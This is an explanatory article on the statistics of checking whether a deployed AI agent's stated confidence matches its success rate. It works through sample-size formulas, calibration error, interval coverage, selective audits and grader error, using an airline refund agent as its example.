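# How much data is needed to tell whether one deployed agent is miscalibrated

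## What it means for an agent's stated confidence to be miscalibrated

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps. For example, it might read a customer's email, look up the booking, issue a refund and write a reply. Many agents can also report, on finishing, how likely it is that they did the task correctly. An agent is calibrated if these reports match how often it succeeds, so that when it reports 90%, it is right nine times in ten. People use the reports to decide which work to accept and which to check by hand, so a mismatch can lead them to make the wrong choice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that put their chance of success on coding tasks at 77% on average but succeeded on only 22%. However, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*,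 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that calibration had improved noticeably in newer models.

An airline might use an agent to handle refunds and rebookings. For each task, the agent states a confidence x between 0 and 1. A person or an automatic check later grades the task, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A task with both numbers is a graded task. The question is how many graded tasks the airline needs to tell whether the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.9.

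### The calibration curve, the gap and the true calibration error

The calibration curve gives the true success rate at each level of stated confidence:

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | stated confidence = x)

The agent is calibrated if r(x) = x for every x it uses. The gap at x is x − r(x), in percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence. An agent that reports 90% and succeeds 80% of the time has a gap of 10 points there. As Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, observe, the curve holds all the information there is about calibration. Any single number compresses it, and the usual compression is the true calibration error, the average size of the gap over all the tasks the agent receives:

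true calibration error = E[ |x − r(x)| ]

Nobody can observe this quantity directly, because r(x) is a long-run rate and the airline has only a finite number of outcomes. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the quantity depends on both the curve and how often the agent uses each level of confidence. The same curve can therefore produce a large error one month and a small one the next.

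Confidence can be calibrated without being informative. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) gives the example of ice hockey, where the home team won 53% of games in one National Hockey League season. A forecaster who gave the home team a 53% chance before every game would be calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell one game from another. Similarly, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is calibrated, but its reports give no hint about which tasks went wrong.

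### The whole task, not the single step

An agent works in steps and can attach a confidence to each. If the steps are independent, good step confidences can be multiplied to get a good confidence for the task, but the product can be wrong if they aren't. Ten independent steps at 99% each give 0.99^10, or about 90%.

The trouble is the word "independent". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show how badly the multiplication can fail with a single fair coin. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and both succeed exactly when the coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% on each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. Now let the second step succeed on tails instead. Each step is still calibrated at 50%, the product is still 25%, and the task never succeeds. For two steps with success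 rates p1 and p2 and correlation ρ, the true rate is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

so two steps at 95% give 90.3% if they are independent and 92.6% if their correlation is 0.5. Step confidences alone carry no information about ρ.

A second difficulty is that a step often has no clear right answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that long tasks can be completed in many valid ways, so "was this step correct?" is poorly defined, and that confidence should instead track the probability that the whole attempt succeeds. An agent can state that probability at any point, but thirty statements during one task share a single outcome, so they are not thirty separate pieces of evidence. Hathidara notes that error bars are too narrow when they treat such steps as separate observations.

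An agent's confidence can also depend on when the agent states it. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the average estimate for coding runs by the model GPT-5.2-Codex was 67% a quarter of the way through and 47% three-quarters of the way through. Estimates made at different points are different forecasts and would need separate calibration checks. From here on, the unit is the whole task, with one confidence, stated when the agent finishes, and one outcome.

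### Three shapes of miscalibration

An agent could be overconfident across the board. The obvious way to describe this, a gap of 10 points everywhere, breaks down near the end of the scale, since an agent that reports 5% cannot succeed −5% of the time. Working with odds avoids the problem. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and Guthrie and Franck use a function that raises the odds to a power c and multiplies them by d:

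g(x) = d·x^c / (d·x^c + (1−x)^c)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log-odds of g(x) = c·(log-odds of x) + log d

Here d is the shift and c is the scale. If both equal 1, then g(x) = x and the agent is calibrated. Otherwise g(x) models the calibration curve.

An agent with a pure shift might have c = 1 and d = 4/9. When it states 90%, which is odds of 9, its actual odds are 9 × 4/9 = 4, a success rate of 80%. An agent whose confidence is too extreme might have d = 1 and c = 0.5. When it states 90%, its actual odds are √9 = 3, a success rate of 75%. When it states 10%, which is odds of 1/9, its actual odds are 1/3, a success rate of 25%. This agent is overconfident when it expects success and too pessimistic when it expects failure.

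| Stated confidence | True rate, shift (d = 4/9, c = 1) | Gap | True rate, too extreme (d = 1, c = 0.5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | +5.3 | 25.0% | −15.0 |
| 50% | 30.8% | +19.2 | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| 70% | 50.9% | +19.1 | 60.4% | +9.6 |
| 90% | 80.0% | +10.0 | 75.0% | +15.0 |
| 99% | 97.8% | +1.2 | 90.9% | +8.1 |

A shift that is constant in log-odds varies widely in percentage points, so an agent's calibration error depends on the mix of confidences it reports. If the shifted agent reports 90% on every task, its true calibration error is 10 points. If easier work arrives and it reports 99% on four tasks in five and 90% on the fifth, the error drops to about 3 points, even though its calibration curve hasn't changed.

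Fitted values can be much more extreme than these. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) fitted the function to a neural network that sorts photographs into vehicles and animals. The fitted values on 10,000 test images were d = 0.89 and c = 0.17, which means that when the network gave "vehicle" a score of 99%, the photograph showed a vehicle only about 66% of the time.

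The remaining shape is an error confined to one range. An agent might be calibrated everywhere except at 90%, where it succeeds 80% of the time. No choice of d and c can produce this pattern, because they describe a straight line. For such cases, Vaicenavicius and colleagues average the error only over predictions in a chosen region. If the agent states 90% on two tasks in five, its error is 10 points within that region and 4 points overall, so the overall figure understates the error on the affected tasks by more than half.

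For any positive d and c, g(1) = 1, so the function also cannot describe an agent that reports 100% confidence and sometimes fails. This is a common case. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for their confidence on three question-answering datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Anyone fitting d and c to such data has to recode 100% as a slightly lower value or treat it separately.

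### The expected calibration error, by hand

The usual estimate of the true calibration error is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the graded tasks into groups (or "bins") by stated confidence, compares mean confidence with the observed success rate in each, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |mean confidence in group b − success rate in group b|

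where n_b is the number of tasks in group b and n is the total. Suppose the airline has graded twenty tasks:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Difference | Weighted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −5 | 4/20 × 5 = 1.00 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +20 | 5/20 × 20 = 5.00 |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 75% | +15 | 8/20 × 15 = 6.00 |
| 95% | 3 | 3 | 100% | −5 | 3/20 × 5 = 0.75 |

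The last column adds up to an ECE of 12.75 points. With the signs kept, the average gap in the sample is 9.25 points, because the agent's mean confidence was 84.25% and it succeeded on 15 of 20 tasks, or 75%.

The ECE depends on how the tasks are grouped. Putting the 90% and 95% tasks into one group lets their opposite errors partly cancel, and the ECE falls to 11.25. The effect of grouping can be much larger. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine images in five equal-width bins. With ten bins, the same images give 0.18, or 0.24 if a score of exactly 0.70 goes into the higher of the two adjacent bins. The ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, even for a calibrated agent.

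### What luck can do

The airline's agent succeeded on six of the eight tasks where it reported 90% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would do at least this badly about one time in five. For such an agent, each task is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "success" nine times in ten. The chance of no failures in eight tosses is 0.9^8, or 43%, and the chance of exactly one is 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7, or 38%, which leaves 19% for two or more.

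This is sampling error, the difference between the success rate in a sample and the true rate that is due to chance alone. Its typical size for n tasks with true success rate p is √(p(1−p)/n). For twenty tasks with a true success rate of 90%, it is 6.7 points, which is uncomfortably close to the 10-point gap the airline might want to find.

A test is a rule for deciding when noisy results justify a signal. Say the airline grades twenty tasks, all with a stated confidence of 90%, and signals if five or more fail. A calibrated agent would fail two on average, but it has a 4.3% chance of failing five or more, which is the test's false-alarm rate. Power is the chance of a signal when a gap of a given size exists. If the true success rate is 80%, the test's power is only 37%, so it misses this 10-point gap more often than it detects it.

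| Signal at | False-alarm rate (true rate 90%) | Power, 10-point gap (true rate 80%) | Power, 20-point gap (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures | 13% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more failures | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more failures | 1.1% | 20% | 58% |

Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely. Grading more tasks can reduce both. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 16 or more failures, the false-alarm rate is 4.0% and the power to detect a 10-point gap is 87%.

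The 4.3% false-alarm rate applies to each test. If the airline runs the test on a fresh batch of twenty every week, a calibrated agent has about a 90% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year.

### One deployment is not a benchmark

Most published measurements of calibration come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key. Rabanser and colleagues computed the ECE of agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, and ran every task five times. The airline's agent, however, handles each task only once, and grading costs money, so the airline may have only dozens or hundreds of graded tasks. Data on agents are scarce even in research, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) lists model computation, tool use and human evaluation among the reasons.

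Those tasks will probably carry only a handful of different confidence values. Dai and Wang found that each model's three favourite numbers covered between 78% and 92% of its answers, and that models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), written-out confidences took between 8 and 12 distinct values on a dataset. These were questions and classification problems rather than agents' tasks, but there is little reason to expect agents to grade their confidence much more finely. Each value can therefore form its own group without bins, as in the table of twenty tasks, but most of the curve can't be observed. If an agent reports 90% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, a pure shift with d = 4/9 and a pure scale with c = 0.63 fit equally well, and no amount of further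 data at 90% can separate them.

Benchmark tasks can also come in any order, but the order of outcomes matters in a deployment. A run of failures last week means something different from the same failures spread over a year. Because outcomes arrive one at a time, evaluators may be tempted to check after every task and stop when the results look bad, which a test designed for one fixed batch does not account for.

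An agent can also become miscalibrated when its mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent always reports 90% confidence, but succeeds on 95% of refunds and 80% of rebookings. If two-thirds of its tasks are refunds and the rest are rebookings, it succeeds on 90% overall and is calibrated. If a storm then grounds flights and rebookings rise to half of its tasks, its success rate drops to 87.5%. The change in task mix alone has made the agent overconfident by 2.5 points.

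An agent is miscalibrated if its success rate differs from the confidence it states. Whether its calibration has changed is a separate question, which requires comparing its recent record with its earlier one. An agent that has always succeeded on 80% of the tasks where it stated 90% confidence is miscalibrated, but its calibration has not changed. Old data make an estimate of a stable gap more precise, but they can also hide a new one. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of the first 500, then on 80% of the next 50. Its overall success rate is 490 out of 550, or 89.1%, which is less than one point below its stated confidence.

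## How many graded tasks are needed to detect an average gap

The simplest test of calibration compares an agent's number of successes with the sum of its stated confidences, which is the number of successes to expect if it is calibrated. If the actual number falls short by more than luck can plausibly explain, the agent is overconfident on average. In the airline's twenty graded tasks, the confidences add up to 16.85 and the agent succeeded 15 times, a shortfall of 1.85.

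This test measures only the average gap between the agent's confidence and its accuracy, so overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another. But it needs far fewer graded tasks than estimating the whole calibration curve.

### How large a shortfall luck can produce

Take one task with a stated confidence of p. If the agent is calibrated, the outcome Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Y² always equals Y, so the mean of Y² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives p − p², or p(1−p). The variances of independent outcomes add up, so for a batch of tasks

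V = Σ p(1−p)

z = (Σ p − number of successes) / √V

For a calibrated agent, z roughly follows the standard normal curve, so signalling whenever z is above 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per test. If tasks tend to fail together, √V understates the noise and false alarms become more common.

For the airline's twenty tasks, V is 2.50 and √V is 1.58, so z is 1.85/1.58 = 1.17, which is too small for the test to signal miscalibration. The normal curve gives a calibrated agent a 12% chance of a shortfall at least this large. An exact calculation over every combination of successes and failures gives 19%, so the normal curve is only a rough guide with twenty tasks.

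Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, made the same comparison and found a much larger gap. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After they removed problems that were badly posed or already solved, 87 remained. The stated probabilities added up to 53.67, but the model settled only 9, about ten standard deviations fewer. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated model would settle 9 or fewer with probability 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Some of the problems were linked (one line of argument settled three of them), so the true probability is larger, but a shortfall of about 45 successes is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

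### The sample-size formula

How many tasks should the airline grade before it runs the test? Suppose the agent states the same confidence c every time and its true success rate is a. (This c has nothing to do with the scale parameter in the odds function.) After n tasks the average shortfall is n(c−a). The test signals if the shortfall exceeds z_a·√(n·c(1−c)), where z_a sets the false-alarm rate. The actual shortfall varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(n·a(1−a)), so the average has to clear the threshold by z_b of these standard deviations, where z_b sets the power:

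n(c−a) = z_a·√(n·c(1−c)) + z_b·√(n·a(1−a))

Dividing by √n and solving gives

n = ((z_a·√(c(1−c)) + z_b·√(a(1−a))) / (c−a))²

For a 5% false alarm rate per test and 80% power, z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 0.842. If the agent's average stated confidence is 90% and it succeeds 80% of the time, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4 = 0.830. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 and squaring gives 68.9, so the airline needs 69 tasks.

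| Stated confidence | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 69 | 253 | 1,471 |
| 70% | 35 | 136 | 534 | 3,286 |

If the airline grades twenty tasks a week and tests once at the end, it needs four weeks to look for a 10-point gap, 13 weeks for a 5-point gap and 74 weeks for a 2-point gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks because halving the sampling error takes four times the data. From 10 points to 5, the multiple is 3.7 rather than 4 because outcomes vary slightly less at an 85% success rate than at 80%. The 70% row has higher numbers because the variance of each outcome, p(1−p), is 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%.

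These figures are for overconfidence only. Testing for underconfidence as well, with the same 5% false-alarm rate split between the two directions, takes 86 tasks instead of 69.

The formula also assumes that the agent reports the same confidence on every task. Varied confidence reduces the number of tasks needed, provided that the variation reflects real differences between tasks. If an agent always reports 60% confidence and succeeds 50% of the time, detecting its overconfidence takes 151 tasks. Another agent might report 90% on half its tasks and 30% on the rest, and be overconfident by 10 points on both. Its average confidence and average gap are the same, but 95 tasks are enough, because outcomes at 90% and 30% are more predictable than outcomes at 60%.

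One reason to use the confidence an agent states at the end of a task is that it can distinguish successes from failures better than earlier confidence does. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence of web-research agents at every step. Halfway through a task, a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the end, it had higher confidence 85% of the time.

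### Checking the formula with exact probabilities

The formula approximates the whole-number count of failures with a smooth curve. With 69 tasks and a stated confidence of 90%, the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% is 12 failures. The exact false-alarm rate is then 4.0%, and the power to detect a 10-point gap is 75%, below the 80% target. The smallest batch that meets both targets is 78 tasks, with a threshold of 13 failures. A 20-point gap requires 25 tasks, while the formula gives 20.

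The approximation gets worse as stated confidence approaches 100%. For an agent that says 99% and succeeds 89% of the time, the formula gives 19 tasks, but the exact answer is 27. At a stated confidence of 100%, the formula is no use, because a calibrated agent would never fail and a single failure shows miscalibration. If an agent that says 100% succeeds 90% of the time, 16 tasks give an 81% chance of seeing at least one failure.

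### Which gap to plan for

Nobody knows a in advance, so the airline has to choose a gap worth finding. It can base this choice on costs. Suppose a human check costs $3 and catches any mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $20. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 3/20, or 15%. At a stated confidence of 90%, the airline would skip the check, which would be the wrong choice if the true success rate were below 85%. The gap worth finding is therefore 5 points, which takes about 253 tasks to detect.

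Published measurements show what gaps to expect. Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against a true success rate of 35%. They averaged 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Roughly ten tasks are enough to detect gaps this large. The formula gives 9, 4 and 12 tasks, and calculating with exact probabilities raises the first two to 11 and 6.

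When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the gap fell from 39 points to 26 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Detecting a 20-point gap takes about 36 tasks, compared with 12 for a 34-point gap.

Some agents on later models have much smaller gaps. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 41 finance and insurance questions, which they answered from a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time, a gap of 15.6 points. Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% and was right 89.4% of the time, a gap of just over 2 points. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps may be smaller.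 Repeated answers to the same question are also not independent evidence.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting them. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two small models were overconfident by more, Tmax-9B by 22 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, each gap was 2 or 3 points wider.

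The table applies the formula to these results as if each agent had stated its average confidence on every task. The single-digit entries are a little too low, for the reason given above.

| Agent and tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Tasks needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, coding | 77% | 22% | 4 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | 5 | Khaitan and colleagues |
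| Qwen3.5-9B, command line | 80% | 42% | 8 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, coding | 73% | 35% | 9 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, document search | 98.5% | 82.9% | 11 | Sánchez |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 61% | 27% | 12 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Tmax-9B, command line | 77% | 55% | 26 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2, command line | 86% | 73% | 54 | Suvarna and colleagues |
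| Claude Fable 5, document search | 92% | 89% | about 930 | Sánchez |

The rows show that the number of tasks needed can vary more than a hundredfold, and that the gap can differ widely within one model family. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident by 51 points on research mathematics, while GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points on document search. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ and some agents gave their confidence before starting and others afterwards.

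The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's confidence on questions it got wrong. Training the model to search the web raised this confidence from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions. Training it to run code lowered the confidence from 97% to 89% on one set of mathematics problems. The airline's agent looks things up in a booking system, and we can't tell from either result how far off its confidence will be.

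Gaps may be shrinking. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, enough to detect a gap of two to four points. Every model was overconfident, but among the Claude models the gap fell steadily as general ability rose. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. Hathidara rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of the whole attempt, and its ECE in a text-based household game fell from 42 points to below 12. If an average gap shrank by the same factor, detecting it would take about twelve times as many tasks.

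### Showing that an agent is calibrated

If the airline has read about 40-point gaps, grades ten tasks and gets no signal, it has learned very little about smaller gaps. With ten tasks and a stated confidence of 90%, the threshold has to be four failures, and an agent with a 10-point gap would reach it only 12% of the time.

To show that an agent is calibrated, the airline needs an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin and declares the agent close enough only if the data contradict this. The same formula applies, with the assumed and true success rates swapped. For a margin of 5 points at a stated confidence of 90%, the assumed success rate is 85%. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, an 80% chance of ruling out 85% takes 283 tasks. Ruling out underconfidence of 5 points as well takes about 315 tasks.

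About twenty tasks can reveal that an agent is off by 20 points, but an agent that shows no detectable gap on twenty tasks could still be off by 5 or 10. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 253 tasks. Ruling out overconfidence of more than 2 points takes 1,549, and no finite number of tasks can show that the gap is exactly zero.

Real agents are also unlikely to be perfectly calibrated, which makes equivalence harder to show. If the agent succeeds 88% of the time, a 2-point gap that the airline would tolerate, the test has to distinguish 88% from 85% instead of 90% from 85%, and the number of tasks needed rises from 283 to 824.

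### Choosing the number of tasks by the width of an interval

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they check a model that predicts patients' risks. They usually want to know how large its errors are, and so they choose a sample size that will give a narrow enough confidence interval. For a success rate p and a 95% interval that extends w on either side, the calculation is

n = 1.96²·p(1−p) / w²

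At a success rate of 90%, the airline would need 35 tasks for an interval of plus or minus 10 points, 139 for 5 points and 865 for 2 points. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give an equivalent formula for the ratio of observed to expected events:

N = (1−φ) / (φ·SE²)

Here φ is the proportion of cases in which the event happens, and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio.

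An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. It fits agents badly because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 1,000 tasks to produce 100 failures, while one that succeeds half the time would meet the rule after about 200, even though detecting a 10-point gap takes fewer tasks for the first agent. Riley and colleagues object to the rule because precision also depends on other factors, such as the distribution of the predictions. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 events and 200 non-events can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration.

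Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts which covid patients will deteriorate in hospital. About 43% of patients did. Checking the overall total takes 423 patients, and checking the calibration slope takes 949. The slope corresponds to the scale parameter in the odds function and shows whether predictions are too extreme. They also simulated repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated model and drew the calibration curve from each. With 949 patients, the curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Under the 100-event rule, which here means 233 patients, they differed by 20 to 25. With only 100 patients, the observed rate at a predicted 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%.

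Estimating the slope requires predictions that are spread out. When Riley and colleagues assumed a narrower range of predictions, 949 patients were no longer enough. Many agents report only a handful of values, all of them high, so the airline will probably need more than 949 tasks to estimate the slope.

If the airline only wants to know whether to stop trusting the agent's 90% confidence, a test needs fewer graded tasks than an interval, and a gross fault will show up within a few dozen. But a test that signals a fault does not give the size of the gap, and its sample size depends on a gap chosen beforehand. An interval gives a range of plausible gaps whatever the result, and the airline needs that range to correct the agent's confidence or compare the gap with its break-even point. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021)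 covers both approaches, with sample sizes for a chosen precision and for the power to detect a difference from a target value.

An interval whose half-width equals the gap won't reliably detect it. Suppose the true success rate is 80% and the airline grades 62 tasks, enough for an interval of plus or minus 10 points. The observed rate will be above 80% about half the time, and the interval will then include the stated 90%. To exclude 90% in four samples out of five, the half-width has to be about 7 points, which takes 126 tasks. The one-sided test needed only 69, partly because it ignores underconfidence.

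### How often an interval contains the true rate

A 95% interval should contain the true success rate in 95% of samples. The percentage of samples in which it does is called its coverage, and the textbook interval's coverage is well below 95% when there are few tasks. That interval is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. If the agent succeeds on every task, p̂(1−p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% succeeds on all fifteen tasks in 21% of fifteen-task samples, and in each of those samples the interval excludes the true rate.

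The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. For 18 successes in 20 tasks, it runs from 70% to 97%. So even when the observed rate matches a stated confidence of 90%, twenty tasks cannot rule out a gap of nearly 20 points.

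Exact binomial probabilities give the coverage of both intervals for a true success rate of 90%:

| Graded tasks | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% |
| 30 | 81% | 97% |
| 50 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 93% | 94% |

Coverage does not rise smoothly, because failures come in whole numbers. With 30 tasks and one failure, for example, the textbook interval starts at 90.2% and narrowly excludes the true rate.

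Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many more methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the observed outcomes and measures how much their averages vary. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. When the simulations compared two systems on the same pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap method reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items. Part of the problem is that if the original sample contains no failures, the new samples won't either, so the interval has zero width, as the textbook interval does.

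Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. An exact binomial test has no such minimum. If an agent states 90% confidence on eight tasks and fails four, the airline has good reason to stop relying on the 90%, because a calibrated agent would fail four or more only 0.5% of the time. But the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 22% to 78%, so the airline would have to grade many more tasks to learn what figure to use instead.

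## Grading the agent's tasks: late, selective, mistaken and correlated outcomes

The sample sizes so far assume that the graded tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, that every grade is correct, and that the tasks' outcomes are independent of one another. Few deployments meet these conditions. If the sample isn't random or some grades are wrong, grading more tasks makes the airline's estimate more precise but doesn't correct the resulting error.

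### Selective grading

Suppose the airline learns how a task went only when the customer writes back, and that half of customers write back after a failure but only a tenth do after a success. If the agent succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks, the airline will learn of about 90 successes and 50 failures, so the agent will appear to succeed on 90 of 140 tasks, or 64%. An agent that states 90% confidence on these tasks is perfectly calibrated, but a test will usually flag it as overconfident after about a dozen graded tasks.

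A service desk can create the same problem by sending human reviewers only the cases that look doubtful. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average of such reviews can stay biased no matter how many are collected.

If graded tasks aren't selected at random, their outcomes show very little about the overall success rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates by assuming first that every ungraded task failed and then that every one succeeded. With the airline's 140 replies, the success rate over all 1,000 tasks could be anything from 9% to 95%.

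The remedy is to grade a random sample of the silent tasks too, with a known probability, and to weight each graded task by the inverse of its probability. Over N tasks, graded or not, the average gap is then estimated by

estimated gap = (1/N) · Σ (stated confidence − outcome) / (probability of grading)

where the sum runs over the graded tasks. Say the airline keeps all 140 replies and audits one in ten of the 860 silent tasks. It will find about 5 failures among the 86 audits, and each of them stands for ten. The estimated number of failures is 50 + 5 × 10 = 100, which is correct. In the formula, the replies add 36 to the sum and the audits subtract 36, so the estimated gap is zero. The airline never needs to know how likely a customer is to write back.

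*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random audits by default when there is a budget for human graders, because the method's validity depends on probabilities that the evaluator controls.

The 86 audits and 140 replies together estimate the success rate about as precisely as 175 tasks chosen at random, so the replies are still useful once the audits correct for their bias. Very low audit probabilities make the estimate much less precise. If the airline audited one silent task in a hundred, it would grade about nine, and each failure among them would move the estimated success rate by 10 points.

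The airline could also audit more heavily where outcomes are harder to predict. The standard rule sets a task's audit probability in proportion to √(p(1−p)), where p is its chance of success, so a task with a 50% chance of success would be 1.7 times as likely to be audited as one with a 90% chance. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, auditing every task at the same rate gave a variance only 8% above the best possible, so the gain from varying the rate was small. Ao and colleagues found that a similar rule cut costs by about half, but they were picking the best of several service configurations.

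Selection that depends only on stated confidence does less damage, because the success rate at each confidence level is still right and only the overall average needs to be reweighted. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, where the true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 graded answers, the typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from every group. Sampling at random, without regard to confidence, would give about 2.8 points. Taking equal numbers is therefore a poor way to estimate the average gap, although it gives more information about rarely used confidence levels.

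### Mistaken grades

Suppose the grader gets 5% of successes and 5% of failures wrong. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then has a recorded success rate of

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

The mistakes don't cancel, because there are nine times as many successes as failures to misgrade. By the sample-size formula, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of flagging this calibrated agent as miscalibrated after about 390 tasks. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that neither more tasks nor a majority vote among graders removes this bias in general.

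A lenient grader can make an overconfident agent look better calibrated than it is. If the grader passes 30% of failures and rejects only 2% of successes, an agent that states 90% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time has a recorded success rate of 84.4%. The gap between confidence and success shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, and detecting it takes about 204 tasks instead of 69.

Many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work. Its sensitivity is the share of successes it passes, and its specificity is the share of failures it rejects. If both are known, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a formula from 1978:

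true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the grader with 5% errors, this gives (0.86 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9 = 90%. Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to single outcomes, so it also works within each confidence group. A recorded success counts as 1.056 and a recorded failure as −0.056. The correction makes the estimate noisier, so detecting a 10-point gap takes 106 tasks instead of 69, even when the airline knows the error rates exactly.

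Usually it has to estimate them, by having a careful person regrade some of the tasks. This adds two terms to the variance of the corrected rate, which Lee and colleagues give as

variance = [ p(1−p)/n + θ²·q1(1−q1)/m1 + (1−θ)²·q0(1−q0)/m0 ] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

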